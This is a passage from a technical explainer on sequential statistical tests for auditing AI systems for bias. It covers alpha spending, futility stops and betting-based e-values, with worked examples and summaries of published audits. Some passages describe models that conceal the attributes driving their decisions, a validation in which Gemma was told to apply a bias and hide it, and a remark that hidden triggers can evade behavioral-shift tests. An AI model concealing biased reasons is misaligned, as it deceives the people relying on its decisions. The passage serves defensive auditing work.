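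The auditor can also estimate the tilt during the audit, using the earlier pairs to compute the likelihood ratio for each new pair. Fischer and Ramdas show that the false positive guarantee still holds as long as the estimate doesn't use the new pair. If the auditor instead fits the tilt to all the data, including the latest pair, the ratio is too favorable to the alternative and the 1/α threshold no longer guarantees the false positive rate. Generalized likelihood-ratio tests fit all the data this way, so they need different thresholds.

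Neither a mixture nor a running estimate has a lower boundary, so an auditor testing a fair system could keep paying for queries indefinitely. The auditor can add a futility stop, which ends a test that is unlikely to reach a finding, or stop when the money runs out. Stopping in either way can't raise the false positive rate, because it never produces a report of bias, but it can reduce the power. An auditor who wants to promise 80% power therefore has to calculate or simulate the power for the chosen weights, stopping rule and budget.

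## How does alpha spending allow planned interim checks?

Wald's test requires a check after every discordant pair and has no maximum length. Many auditors have a fixed budget and receive answers in batches, partly because batches are cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, charged Arcuschin and colleagues half price for batched queries. Group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials, suits these conditions. The auditor fixes a maximum number of matched pairs, plans a few checks, and sets thresholds stricter than the usual 1.96, so that a fair system has a 5% chance in total of crossing any of them.

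### Constant and falling thresholds

Many sets of thresholds meet that condition. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. For five equally spaced looks, that threshold is a z-score of 2.41, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a very high threshold and lowering it at each look. Their thresholds for five looks are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The tables in the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023) and in Zhang's notes both give these values.

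The next table applies both designs to the running example. The lead is the number of discordant pairs that favor one group minus the number that favor the other. The auditor reports a bias if the lead reaches the z threshold times the square root of the expected number of discordant pairs.

| Look | Pocock: pairs so far | Threshold | Lead needed | O'Brien–Fleming: pairs so far | Threshold | Lead needed |
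|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 2.41 | 11 | 179 | 4.56 | 19 |
| 2 | 428 | 2.41 | 16 | 358 | 3.23 | 19 |
| 3 | 642 | 2.41 | 19 | 537 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 4 | 856 | 2.41 | 22 | 716 | 2.28 | 19 |
| 5 | 1,070 | 2.41 | 25 | 895 | 2.04 | 19 |

Under the falling O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the auditor thus reports a bias at any look where one group is ahead by at least about 19 discordant pairs. The first look would come after only about 18 discordant pairs, so the audit could not stop there even if all of them favored group A.

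*From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 61% of published group sequential trials use O'Brien–Fleming rules. Researchers prefer them because random swings in a small sample can produce false or exaggerated findings. According to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

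A simpler rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, requires a one-sided p-value of 0.001 or less at every look before the last. With five looks, the first four use at most 0.4 percentage points of the 2.5% false positive rate in each direction, which leaves 2.1% for the final test. The rule needs no special software and works with any spacing of the looks. Its drawback is that the threshold drops suddenly at the last look. If the auditor used it with the 895-pair schedule in the table, a lead of 26 at the fourth look would be too small for a finding, but a lead of 20 at the fifth would be enough. The auditor could then report a bias toward group A just after a batch that favored group B. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds fall as steeply as they can without allowing this.

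### Maximum and average size

Stricter thresholds reduce power, so the auditor has to plan for more than the 870 pairs of the fixed-size audit. For five looks and 80% power, Zhang gives a factor of 1.23 for Pocock's design and 1.03 for O'Brien–Fleming's. The average size depends on how likely the audit is to be still running after each look:

| Design | Maximum pairs | Average if the gap is 3 points | Average if the system is fair | Average if 10 of 100 systems have the gap |
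|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 870 | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,070 | 700 | 1,040 | 1,010 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 895 | 710 | 890 | 870 |

A redesigned medical trial provides a check on the Pocock figure. Its five-look design, with a constant threshold and 80% power, averaged 242 patients out of a maximum of 368 when the treatment worked. That is 66% of the maximum, and 66% of 1,070 is about 700.

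Both designs save about a fifth of the pairs when the bias is real but almost none when the system is fair, because a fair system rarely crosses a threshold and the audit usually runs to the end. If most audited systems are fair, the O'Brien–Fleming design therefore uses as many pairs on average as a single test, and Pocock's uses about 140 more. Pocock's design does better when the auditor wants more power. At 90% power, according to Zhang, it averages 68% of the fixed sample size when the effect is real, compared with 75% for O'Brien–Fleming.

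In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) searched by computer for the thresholds that minimize the average sample size when the effect is real. Their best designs were even more lenient at the start than Pocock's. With three looks, the first used 4.5 percentage points of a 5% false positive rate. In simulations, these designs needed 24% to 33% fewer observations on average than O'Brien–Fleming's. But the maximum sample in those simulations was about four times what a single test needs for 80% power, like planning for up to 3,500 pairs to find a gap that takes 870. With that much extra data, an early look is likely to detect the effect. In the running example, where the maximum is close to what the audit needs, Pocock's early leniency saves only about 10 pairs.

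### Spending functions

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. An auditor may not be able to keep to that schedule if, for example, a daily query limit cuts a batch short. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed that the auditor doesn't need to fix the thresholds in advance. It is enough to fix an alpha spending function, which gives the total false positive rate the audit may have used by the time it has collected a fraction *t* of the maximum sample. The most popular function for a one-sided rate α is

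α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z_α/2 / √t)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For α = 2.5%, z_α/2 is 2.24. This function produces thresholds close to O'Brien–Fleming's when the looks are equally spaced. A second one, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), imitates Pocock's. Halfway through the audit, the first has used 6% of the allowed false positive rate and the second 62%.

Suppose the auditor plans for 900 pairs and happens to look after 261 (29%), 495 (55%) and 900. The University of Washington lecture works through a trial with looks at the same fractions, using the O'Brien–Fleming type of function:

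- At 29%, the function allows a total of 0.003% in one direction. A fair system's z-score exceeds 4.00 with that probability, so 4.00 is the threshold.
- At 55%, the total allowed is 0.25%. The auditor solves for the threshold that makes the chance of crossing at either of the first two looks equal to 0.25%, which gives 2.81.
- At the end, the total is 2.5%. The chance of crossing at any of the three looks reaches 2.5% with a final threshold of 1.974.

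Each threshold depends only on the looks so far, so the auditor doesn't need to know when the next look will be. Standard software, such as the R package gsDesign, calculates the thresholds. The gsDesign manual defines the amount spent at a look as the probability that a fair system first crosses a threshold at that look. These amounts add up to the total false positive rate (*Group sequential design theory and notation in brief* gives the notation).

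The maximum of 895 pairs in the running example also depends on the guess that 10% of pairs are discordant. To avoid relying on this guess, Zhang describes planning for a certain precision instead of a certain number of pairs. The auditor would continue until the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.06 points, which takes 895 pairs if 10% are discordant and about 1,790 if 20% are. As with a pilot run, adjusting the maximum this way doesn't raise the false positive rate, because the adjustment doesn't depend on which group the discordant pairs favor.

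### Futility stops

These designs use most of their queries on fair systems, so an auditor can save more queries by also stopping when a finding has become unlikely. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the audit will end with a finding, given the results so far.

Suppose that at the third O'Brien–Fleming look, the 54 discordant pairs split 29 to 25 in favor of group A. The auditor expects about 36 more discordant pairs, and at least 26 of them would have to favor A for the final z-score to pass 2.04. The chance of that, called the conditional power, depends on what the auditor assumes about the remaining pairs. If the assistant really has the 3-point gap, each new discordant pair has a 65% chance of favoring A, and the conditional power is about 23%. If the new pairs favor A at the current rate of 54%, it is about 2%.

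A formula gives nearly the same answer for large samples. Let B = z√t, which grows like a running total. The part still to come is independent of the past and has a mean of θ(1 − t) and a variance of 1 − t, where θ is the expected final z-score. With a final threshold *c*,

conditional power ≈ 1 − Φ( [c − B − θ(1 − t)] / √(1 − t) ).

In the example, *t* is 0.6, B is 0.42 and *c* is 2.04. For a 3-point gap, θ is 2.84, and the formula gives 22%.

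The auditor can also stop at the third look whenever neither group leads by more than 4. About half of the audits of fair systems would end there, which lowers their average size from 890 pairs to about 710. Only about 5% of the audits with a 3-point gap would end there. Most of those would have finished without a finding anyway, so the rule lowers power by less than one percentage point. If 10 of every 100 systems have the gap, the average audit under this rule takes about 710 pairs, 18% fewer than the fixed-size design.

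A futility stop can't create a false positive, so some designs slightly lower the thresholds for reporting a bias. The false positive rate then stays within its target only if the auditor always follows the futility rule. A nonbinding futility rule, which Stata offers as an option, leaves those thresholds unchanged, so the auditor can continue past a futility stop without raising the false positive rate above its target.

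### A staged audit of seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues used both kinds of early stopping in an audit of seven language models. They were looking for "unverbalized biases", their term for attributes that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students.

For each task, OpenAI's o3 model read 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might influence a decision. Another model wrote the paired versions. After a quality check, 90 attributes remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions. Each target model first answered the unmodified applications, and the researchers dropped any attribute that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.

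The rest of the audit ran in stages. The first stage used 200 applications, and later batches were larger. At each stage the researchers did three things:

- They dropped the attribute if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.
- They reported a bias if the p-value from McNemar's test was below a threshold based on the O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes.
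- They dropped the attribute if it had at least 25 discordant pairs and its conditional power, assuming the current trend, was below 1%.

A typical audit took four to six stages, and each reported bias was based on 766 to 2,500 pairs. The researchers found 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Every gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored the minority group. They also found some biases that earlier, manual studies had not covered. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, and both Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

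About two-thirds of the biases crossed a threshold early, but the futility stops probably saved more queries. In the hiring task, they ended 166 tests, each of one attribute on one model, while only 23 tests found a bias. The researchers estimate that early stopping cut the average number of pairs per attribute by about 40%. Running the target models accounted for about 70% of the cost, so the total fell by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. The lower total is about $97 for each bias found.

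The method was tested on Gemma 3 27B, with biases planted through the model's instructions. In 40 cases the model was told to apply a bias and conceal it, and the method detected 34 of them, always with the right direction. It missed the other six because the automated check misclassified the model as having cited the attribute. In another 40 cases the model was told to state its bias openly, and the method correctly excluded all of them. This test shows that the whole procedure works, but it gives little evidence about power for subtle biases, because the concealed instructions told the model always to approve one group and always to reject the other, which would produce gaps far larger than 3 points.

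Other checks suggest that the audit missed many small biases. The researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. They found a gender bias every time and a preference for fluent English four times, but a preference for minority applicants only twice. For nine hiring attributes, they also rewrote the paired résumés three times and remeasured the gaps on the same model without early stopping. The four attributes the audit had reported as biases showed an average gap of 1.6 points, and the five it had not reported showed an average of 2.0. An attribute's absence from the findings is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

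All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The results are therefore more useful as evidence about the method than as a description of current systems.

### Two errors in the calculations

The thresholds in this audit were slightly too lenient. A spending function gives the total false positive rate allowed across all the checks so far, and the auditor has to calculate the threshold for the current check from it. Arcuschin and colleagues instead used the function's value directly as the p-value cutoff at every check. Their final test therefore used the entire allowed rate, although the earlier checks had already used some of it.

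For a single attribute tested at the 5% level with five equally spaced looks, this shortcut would produce z thresholds of 4.38, 3.10, 2.53, 2.19 and 1.96. Each is about 4% below the correct O'Brien–Fleming value, and the false positive rate would be about 6%. The error matters less at the strict levels a Bonferroni correction requires, because a fair system then almost never crosses an early threshold. At the 0.1% level, the false positive rate would be about 0.108%. The looks in this audit were also further apart than equally spaced looks would be, which reduces the excess further.

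The Bonferroni correction probably more than made up for the difference. It allows for the worst case, in which false positives on different attributes never coincide, but many of these attributes overlapped. Six of the hiring attributes with reported biases were versions of gender. In *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*, Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025) developed a method that accounts for such overlap between two related outcomes in cancer trials. It reduced the number of deaths a trial had to observe by about 5%, so a simple Bonferroni correction wastes some power, but not much, when there are only two tests.

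The second error is using confidence intervals that ignore the pairing, which probably explains why a third of them include zero. For example, GPT-4.1 approved female loan applicants 1.7 points more often, with a published interval from −0.9 to 4.2. This result needed a z-score of about 3.2 to pass the most lenient threshold in the audit, which implies a paired interval no wider than 0.6 to 2.8. A reader who relied on the published interval would wrongly dismiss the finding.

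### Stopping at a chosen precision

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM (2026) propose group sequential testing as a general way to evaluate AI models. They calculate Pocock's thresholds with gsDesign and combine them with several stopping rules. A user can stop when a difference becomes significant, when a difference of useful size becomes unlikely, when two models are equivalent to within a set margin, or when the estimate is precise enough.

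They report saving 80% of the evaluation cost on a set of tests for models that process images and text, compared with running all 14,400 questions. That figure is an average over 206 models and applies to measuring one model's score to within 2.5 points. Most of the saving comes from accepting a less precise answer, since a user who wanted that precision could have chosen about 2,900 questions in advance and saved nearly as much. For a margin of 1.5 points, the saving falls to about half. An interval of plus or minus 2.5 points is too wide for the running example, where the gap is 3 points.

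The comparisons between two models are closer to a bias audit. When the models differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically used all the questions without reaching significance. In a third experiment, which tested whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one, the tests used 63% of the questions on average.

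Arviv and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Their method separated 76% of the pairs of models, and the fixed sample separated 55%. Much of the difference comes from having more data, because their method could continue to 14,400 questions. They did not correct for testing many pairs of models, but an auditor who tests many attributes must correct for the number of tests.

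### What breaks the guarantee

A spending function lets the auditor choose when to look, provided the choice doesn't depend on the results. Suppose the auditor checks the score after every pair but counts a look only when the score would cross the threshold for a first look at that moment. The threshold is calculated as if there were only one look, so with the O'Brien–Fleming type of function, the false positive rate rises from 5% to as much as 9%. Scheduling an extra look soon after a near miss is a milder version of the same problem. The auditor can avoid both by writing down the schedule in advance or letting someone who hasn't seen the results decide when to look.

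Arviv and colleagues write that a user can stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees. The guarantee on the false positive rate does hold if the auditor stops without reporting a bias, for example because the money has run out. It doesn't hold if the auditor stops at an unplanned moment because the score looks high and then reports a bias using the threshold from the last planned look.

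Extending the audit past its planned maximum also breaks the guarantee. By the fifth look, the audit has used its entire allowed false positive rate, so any further test pushes the rate above the limit. Suppose an O'Brien–Fleming audit ends after 895 pairs without a finding, and the auditor sends another 179 pairs and tests once more at a threshold of 2.04. If the auditor does this after every audit without a finding, the false positive rate rises to between 6% and 7%. The auditor may extend the audit because fewer or more pairs than expected were discordant, as in Zhang's method, but not because one group's lead was almost large enough for a finding.

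The thresholds also assume that each batch adds independent evidence, so if later batches repeat the same résumés, the auditor has to treat each résumé as one observation.

Ham and colleagues recommend group sequential tests when a budget sets the maximum sample size in advance. For researchers who have plenty of data and want to monitor it indefinitely, they suggest anytime-valid tests, which control the false positive rate at every stopping time.

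## How can an auditor stop at any time and keep the error rate?

A spending function controls the error rate only up to a planned maximum number of pairs, and only if the auditor chooses when to check the results without regard to what they show. An anytime-valid test removes both conditions. The auditor can check after every pair, stop on a promising result, or continue past the planned maximum, and the false positive rate still stays within its target. Most of these tests are based on a betting game in which the auditor bets against the claim that the system is fair.

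### The betting game

The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Before each matched pair, the auditor picks a stake λ between −1 and 1. The pair then gets its usual score *d* of +1, −1 or 0, and the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ*d*.

With λ = 0.3, a pair that favors A raises the wealth by 30%, a pair that favors B lowers it by 30%, and a concordant pair leaves it unchanged. A negative stake is a bet on group B.

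If the system is fair, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the average multiplier is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1 for any stake λ. The auditor can choose each stake using everything seen so far, and the expected wealth remains 1. Stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on, so no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth.

Large winnings are therefore evidence against fairness, and the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how rare they are when the system is fair. Suppose the auditor of a fair system runs at most *n* pairs and stops as soon as the wealth reaches 40. Let *p* be the probability that this happens. The final wealth is at least 40 with probability *p*, and it is never below zero, so its average is at least 40*p*. But the average is 1, so *p* is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. The argument works for every *n*, which means that the limit holds however long the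 audit runs. In general,

probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality, and it gives the auditor a simple rule: report a bias when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The wealth is an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process as a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one that depends on the data. An expected value of at most 1 at each fixed time isn't enough. For example, a measure could equal 40 on one randomly chosen day out of 40 and zero on the others. Its expected value would be 1 every day, but an auditor who waited for the nonzero day would always stop at 40.

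The guarantee holds only if the auditor sets each stake before seeing the answer and each new pair is a fair bet given everything that came before. Repeats of one résumé fail the second requirement because earlier answers help predict later ones, so the auditor still has to treat each scenario as one observation. The auditor can use batches by setting the stake before each batch and multiplying the results in an order fixed in advance. If the wealth reaches 40 partway through a batch, the finding stands even if the wealth drops again by the end, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 40.

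### The best stake

If the assistant really favors group A, a larger stake raises the auditor's expected wealth. But an auditor who stakes everything loses it all on the first pair that favors B. Because the multipliers compound, wealth over a long audit depends on the average growth of its logarithm. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same principle, known as the Kelly criterion, to choose test questions for a language model.

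In the running example, 65% of discordant pairs favor A, so the log-wealth grows per discordant pair by an average of

0.65 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.35 × ln(1 − λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.65/(1 + λ) = 0.35/(1 − λ), and the solution is λ = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. In general the best stake is Δ/ψ, the gap divided by the discordance rate. At λ = 0.3 the log-wealth grows by 0.0457 per discordant pair. Reaching a wealth of 40 requires a log-wealth of 3.69, which takes about 81 discordant pairs, or 807 matched pairs. (The wealth usually lands a little above 40, which adds about 30 pairs to the average.)

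| Stake λ | Growth of log-wealth per discordant pair | Matched pairs to reach 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0251 | 1,471 |
| 0.2 | 0.0404 | 913 |
| **0.3** | **0.0457** | **807** |
| 0.4 | 0.0399 | 924 |
| 0.5 | 0.0210 | 1,761 |
| 0.6 | −0.0152 | usually never |

Moderate errors in the stake cost little. Above about 0.57, however, the auditor tends to lose money even though the assistant is biased.

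The multipliers 1.3 and 0.7 are also the likelihood ratios for a single discordant pair in Wald's test, so the auditor's wealth is Wald's likelihood ratio. Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that the betting test is Wald's test without the lower boundary. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes such tests as Wald's with β set to zero. They never miss the bias if the auditor can wait indefinitely, but a limited budget brings the power below 100%. Wald's test needed only 537 pairs on average for the same gap because it stopped at the lower boundary for a fifth of the biased systems and missed their bias.

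### Learning the stake

The best stake depends on Δ and ψ, which the auditor doesn't know. A simple solution is to let the earlier pairs set it. After *a* discordant pairs for group A and *b* for group B, the auditor stakes

λ = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + 2).

The stake starts at zero and then favors whichever group is ahead. The resulting wealth equals the likelihood ratio averaged with equal weight over every possible tilt from 0% to 100%, so this is a mixture test of the kind Wald tried. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought mixture tests to online experiments, where companies compare two versions of a web page and want to watch the results continuously. Because the stake can favor either group, one process tests for bias in both directions, and the auditor reports a bias when the wealth reaches 20, for a total false positive rate of 5%.

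Learning the stake slows the growth of the auditor's wealth, because the early stakes are poor guesses. After 100 discordant pairs that split 65 to 35, the auditor's wealth is 11.5, compared with 96.6 for a constant stake of 0.3. On average, this auditor needs about 1,050 matched pairs to detect the 3-point gap, roughly 200 more than one who guessed the best stake.

The extra pairs protect against a wrong guess about the size of the gap. If the true gap is 1 point, a constant stake of 0.3 is too large, and the wealth shrinks by an average of 1.6% per discordant pair even though the system is biased. The learned stake detects that gap after roughly 12,000 pairs. If the gap is 5 points, both versions finish after about 350 pairs, while a fixed-size audit planned for a 3-point gap would still run all 870.

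Neither version would have reported a bias in the fair audit that the decimals of *e* simulated.

### The first fairness audits by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies this game to automated decisions. At each step, the auditor receives one decision for each group and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λd, where λ is the stake and d is the difference between the two decisions. An algorithm called the online Newton step then adjusts λ in the direction that would have earned more, keeping it between −½ and ½. The adjustments shrink as results accumulate.

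In a matched-pair audit, the first discordant pair would push this stake from zero to its limit, so the auditor could lose half the wealth on the second discordant pair. The paper's formula also contains what must be a misprint. It subtracts the previous stake when it should add it, so every concordant pair would reverse the direction of the bet. The false positive guarantee would still hold, as it does for any stake set in advance, but the test would lose most of its power.

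If the money runs out before the wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor can finish by drawing one random number U between 0 and 1 and reporting a bias if the wealth is at least U/α. With α = 2.5% and a wealth of 10, that gives a 25% chance of a report. This step is valid and adds power, but the operator of the audited system could reasonably object to a finding that depended on a random draw.

Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps needed to detect a gap is at most on the order of

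(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)).

For a 3-point gap and α = 2.5%, this is about 11,900, nearly 15 times the 807 pairs calculated above. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it isn't meant as a forecast, but most of the excess arises because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the two decisions differ at almost every step. In matched pairs they differ only 10% of the time, and the other 90% of pairs add no noise. The paper also cites a lower bound on the order of σ² log(1/α)/Δ², where σ² is the average squared difference between the two decisions. For matched pairs, σ² equals the discordance rate ψ, so the lower bound is about 410 pairs. The betting test with the best stake needs about twice that, because its average length is close to 2ψ log(1/α)/Δ².

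Chugg and colleagues compared betting with two ways of repeating a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance can produce. They used data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. The models violated equality of opportunity, which requires equal treatment of people who merit the same outcome, by about 3 points for credit and 6 points for insurance. The first method repeated the test after every batch with no correction. It sometimes finished sooner than betting, but only with a false positive rate above 50%. The second halved the significance level at each new batch, which kept the error rate but made the test slow. Betting almost always stopped soonest at any given false positive rate.

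The comparison shows that betting is better than repeating a test carelessly or with a crude correction, which runs the fifth test at a significance level of only α/32. Chugg and colleagues left out other sequential methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether betting is better than a well-planned sequential test.

In another experiment, the model was fair for the first 400 steps and biased afterwards. The betting test kept its error rate and still detected the change. An auditor who monitors a deployed system should use a learned stake, because a constant stake keeps losing wealth while the system is fair. In the running example, an auditor who always stakes 0.3 would have a wealth of about 0.016 after 870 fair pairs. Once the bias appeared, that auditor would need about 1,700 more pairs to reach 40, twice as many as an auditor starting fresh. A learned stake would shrink toward zero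 during the fair period and leave a wealth of about 0.13.

Chugg and colleagues also show how to allow a tolerance, the largest gap that a rule permits. The multiplier becomes 1 + λ(*d* − δ), where δ is the tolerance, so the auditor profits only if the average gap exceeds δ. The test needs many more pairs when the true gap Δ is close to the tolerance, because the number of pairs grows with 1/(Δ − δ)². An auditor needs about 1,800 pairs to show that a 3-point gap exceeds a 1-point tolerance, compared with 807 when the tolerance is zero.

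### Privacy, substituted models and changed behavior

Other audits have used the same test with a different score. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that an algorithm is differentially private, which means that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the distribution of its output. The auditor runs the algorithm repeatedly on two datasets that differ in one record. The multiplier is

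1 + λ[f(X) − f(Y) − τ],

where X and Y are the two outputs, f is a function that tries to tell them apart, and τ is the largest average difference that the privacy promise allows. The auditor learns both f and λ from earlier outputs. The stake can't be negative, because only a difference larger than τ breaks the promise.

This test found violations with a few hundred samples where earlier methods needed about 50,000. For a private method of training neural networks, it found the violation before a single training run had finished, while earlier audits needed the fully trained model. Only part of the improvement comes from stopping early, because González and colleagues also derived a smaller τ from the same privacy promise, which makes any test of this kind more powerful. A bias auditor can't expect a similar reduction for a 3-point gap, because no test can get as much evidence from ten pairs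 as from 870.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) studies services that resell access to language models and may secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. Its method, IRIS, requests random numbers from the service, because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. IRIS fixes the number of queries so that a client knows the price before the audit begins. An appendix compares this approach with two sequential tests, a betting test and Wald's, on simulated services that used a substitute model for 30% of requests. Both sequential tests had a 5% limit on false positives and a maximum of 200 queries.

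The betting test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different size of the same model and 68 when it was a distinct model, and it detected over 99% of both. These query counts are small because random digits distinguish the models easily. The betting test wrongly flagged honest services 0.45% of the time, less than a tenth of the rate it was allowed, while Wald's test wrongly flagged them 2.35% of the time. When the only change was a slightly different temperature, the betting test detected it in about 1% of runs and used all 200 queries in the rest.

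An earlier application is closer to monitoring for bias. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a regulator who has certified a model and wants to know whether the version now on sale still behaves the same way. The regulator sends the same prompts to both versions and scores the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network trained on the earlier batches computes each bet. In tests on three open models, false detections stayed below 4%. When the researchers removed a model's safety training, the test detected almost 80% of even the mildest cases within 2,000 samples. It usually detected a switch to a better translation model within 100 samples.

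Richter and colleagues also included a tolerance, because a test for any difference would eventually flag trivial ones. They set it by measuring how much the scores changed when they altered only the model's sampling settings. They warn that the test is not suited to very narrow changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate. It is also not suited to a hiring audit if the assistant is biased only in a rare kind of application.

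### The cost compared with planned looks

To make the comparison fair, every design in the table has a total false positive rate of at most 5% across both directions and 80% power in the running example. The auditor who bets with a constant stake splits the initial money between a bet on each group and reports a bias when the total wealth reaches 20. The figures for the betting tests are approximate.

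| Design | Maximum pairs | Average if the gap is 3 points | Average if the system is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 895 | 710 | 890 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,070 | 700 | 1,040 |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.3 | 1,180 | 720 | 1,160 |
| Betting, learned stake | 1,600 | 940 | 1,580 |

If the auditor guesses the stake well, betting detects a real bias about as quickly on average as planned looks do. However, it needs a higher maximum number of pairs to reach 80% power. If the audit were capped at 895 pairs, power would fall to about 67% with a constant stake and 48% with a learned one.

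Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with two groups, yes-or-no outcomes and 20 equally spaced looks. The group sequential test had 86.1% power and the betting test 72.3%, although both used about 140 patients per group on average. A Bayesian rule adjusted to the same false positive rate had 68.8%. Without a correction for the repeated looks, false positive rates were 13% to 15%. Under continuous monitoring, however, the betting test had more power than the group sequential test.

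*Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) likewise found that a group sequential test had the highest power throughout its simulations. In *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), betting came close to Pocock's method for larger effects and often needed fewer observations than O'Brien–Fleming's. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed-size test of 2,676 observations had 95% power and an anytime-valid test had 73%, but the anytime-valid test finished much sooner when the true effect was larger than the researchers had planned for. The choice therefore depends partly on how much the auditor trusts the planning figures.

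The averages for fair systems are high because the betting test stops early only when it reports bias. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest a second bet, against the claim that the effect is large enough to matter. In the running example, the auditor would bet against a tilt of 65% or more and stop without a finding once the wealth from this bet reached 5. By Ville's inequality, this rule ends at most 20% of audits in which the gap really is 3 points. For an auditor who tests only for favoritism toward A, the two bets together are Wald's test with the strict boundaries 1/α and β, and the average audit of a fair system takes about 320 pairs.

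### The unused error rate

A betting test with a budget loses power because it doesn't use its whole false positive allowance. If an auditor with a constant stake of 0.3 has an 80% chance of detecting the bias within the budget, then by the argument behind Wald's boundaries, the false positive rate is at most 0.80/40, or 2%, below the 2.5% target. The rest of the allowance is reserved for pairs the auditor will never run.

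Brannath and Fischer show that the auditor can use this reserve by running a further test with an error rate of α times the current wealth. Suppose the wealth is 10 and the auditor can run only one more batch of 270 pairs. The auditor can test that batch alone, once, at a one-sided level of 10 × 2.5% = 25%, and the overall false positive rate remains at most 2.5%. If the gap is 3 points, this test succeeds about three times in four, while continuing to bet would take the wealth from 10 to 40 only about three times in five. The final lottery that Chugg and colleagues propose has the same 25% allowance but uses no new evidence. To get the extra power, the auditor has to accept the last test's result as final.

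*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any fixed-size test can be made anytime-valid without losing power at the planned end. At each point, the auditor calculates the probability, given the results so far, that the final test would report a bias if the system were fair. An auditor who stops early may report a bias with that probability.

In the running example, suppose group A leads by 13 discordant pairs halfway through the 870, which is the expected lead for a 3-point gap. If the remaining pairs came from a fair system, the final test would still report a bias about 21% of the time. An auditor who stopped there could therefore report a bias only by a random draw with a 21% chance of doing so. This method keeps the 80% power of the 870-pair test, but it rarely allows a definite finding much before the end. Betting has less power at the planned end, but in exchange it allows definite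 early findings and lets the auditor continue indefinitely.

Being able to resume an audit is valuable when the budget is uncertain. Suppose the audit stops after 870 pairs with a wealth of 10 and no finding, and a funder later pays for more. The auditor can resume from 10 and, if the gap is 3 points, will need about 300 more pairs on average to detect it. Another team could also take over the audit and multiply its own results into the same wealth. An auditor who had used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds would already have used up the allowed error rate.

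## Does choosing queries adaptively reduce the number needed?

An auditor can use the results so far to decide when to stop (adaptive stopping) and what to send next (adaptive selection). For example, if the first few nursing applications produced a lopsided split, the auditor could select more nursing applications to send. An audit can use either method without the other.

*Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (Li, Kadambi and colleagues, 2023) combines sequential testing with adaptive querying. The method suits a researcher who has many measurements that are easy to collect, but finds it hard to learn which group each one belongs to. A classifier predicts which measurements are most closely tied to group membership, and the researcher looks up the groups for those next, updating the classifier after each one. The null hypothesis is that the groups don't differ anywhere. If it is true,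 no choice of measurements can create a difference, so the false positive rate stays within its limit whatever rule picks the next one.

### Aiming at borderline applications

In a hiring audit, borderline applications are the obvious ones to query. Very strong and very weak applicants get the same decision under either name, so most discordant pairs come from applications near the cutoff. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate when they act. One hiring model in it accepted 99.3% of the profiles designed as clear acceptances, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clear rejections. At those rates, at most 1.4% of matched pairs made from clear acceptances and 0.4% of those made from clear rejections could be discordant.

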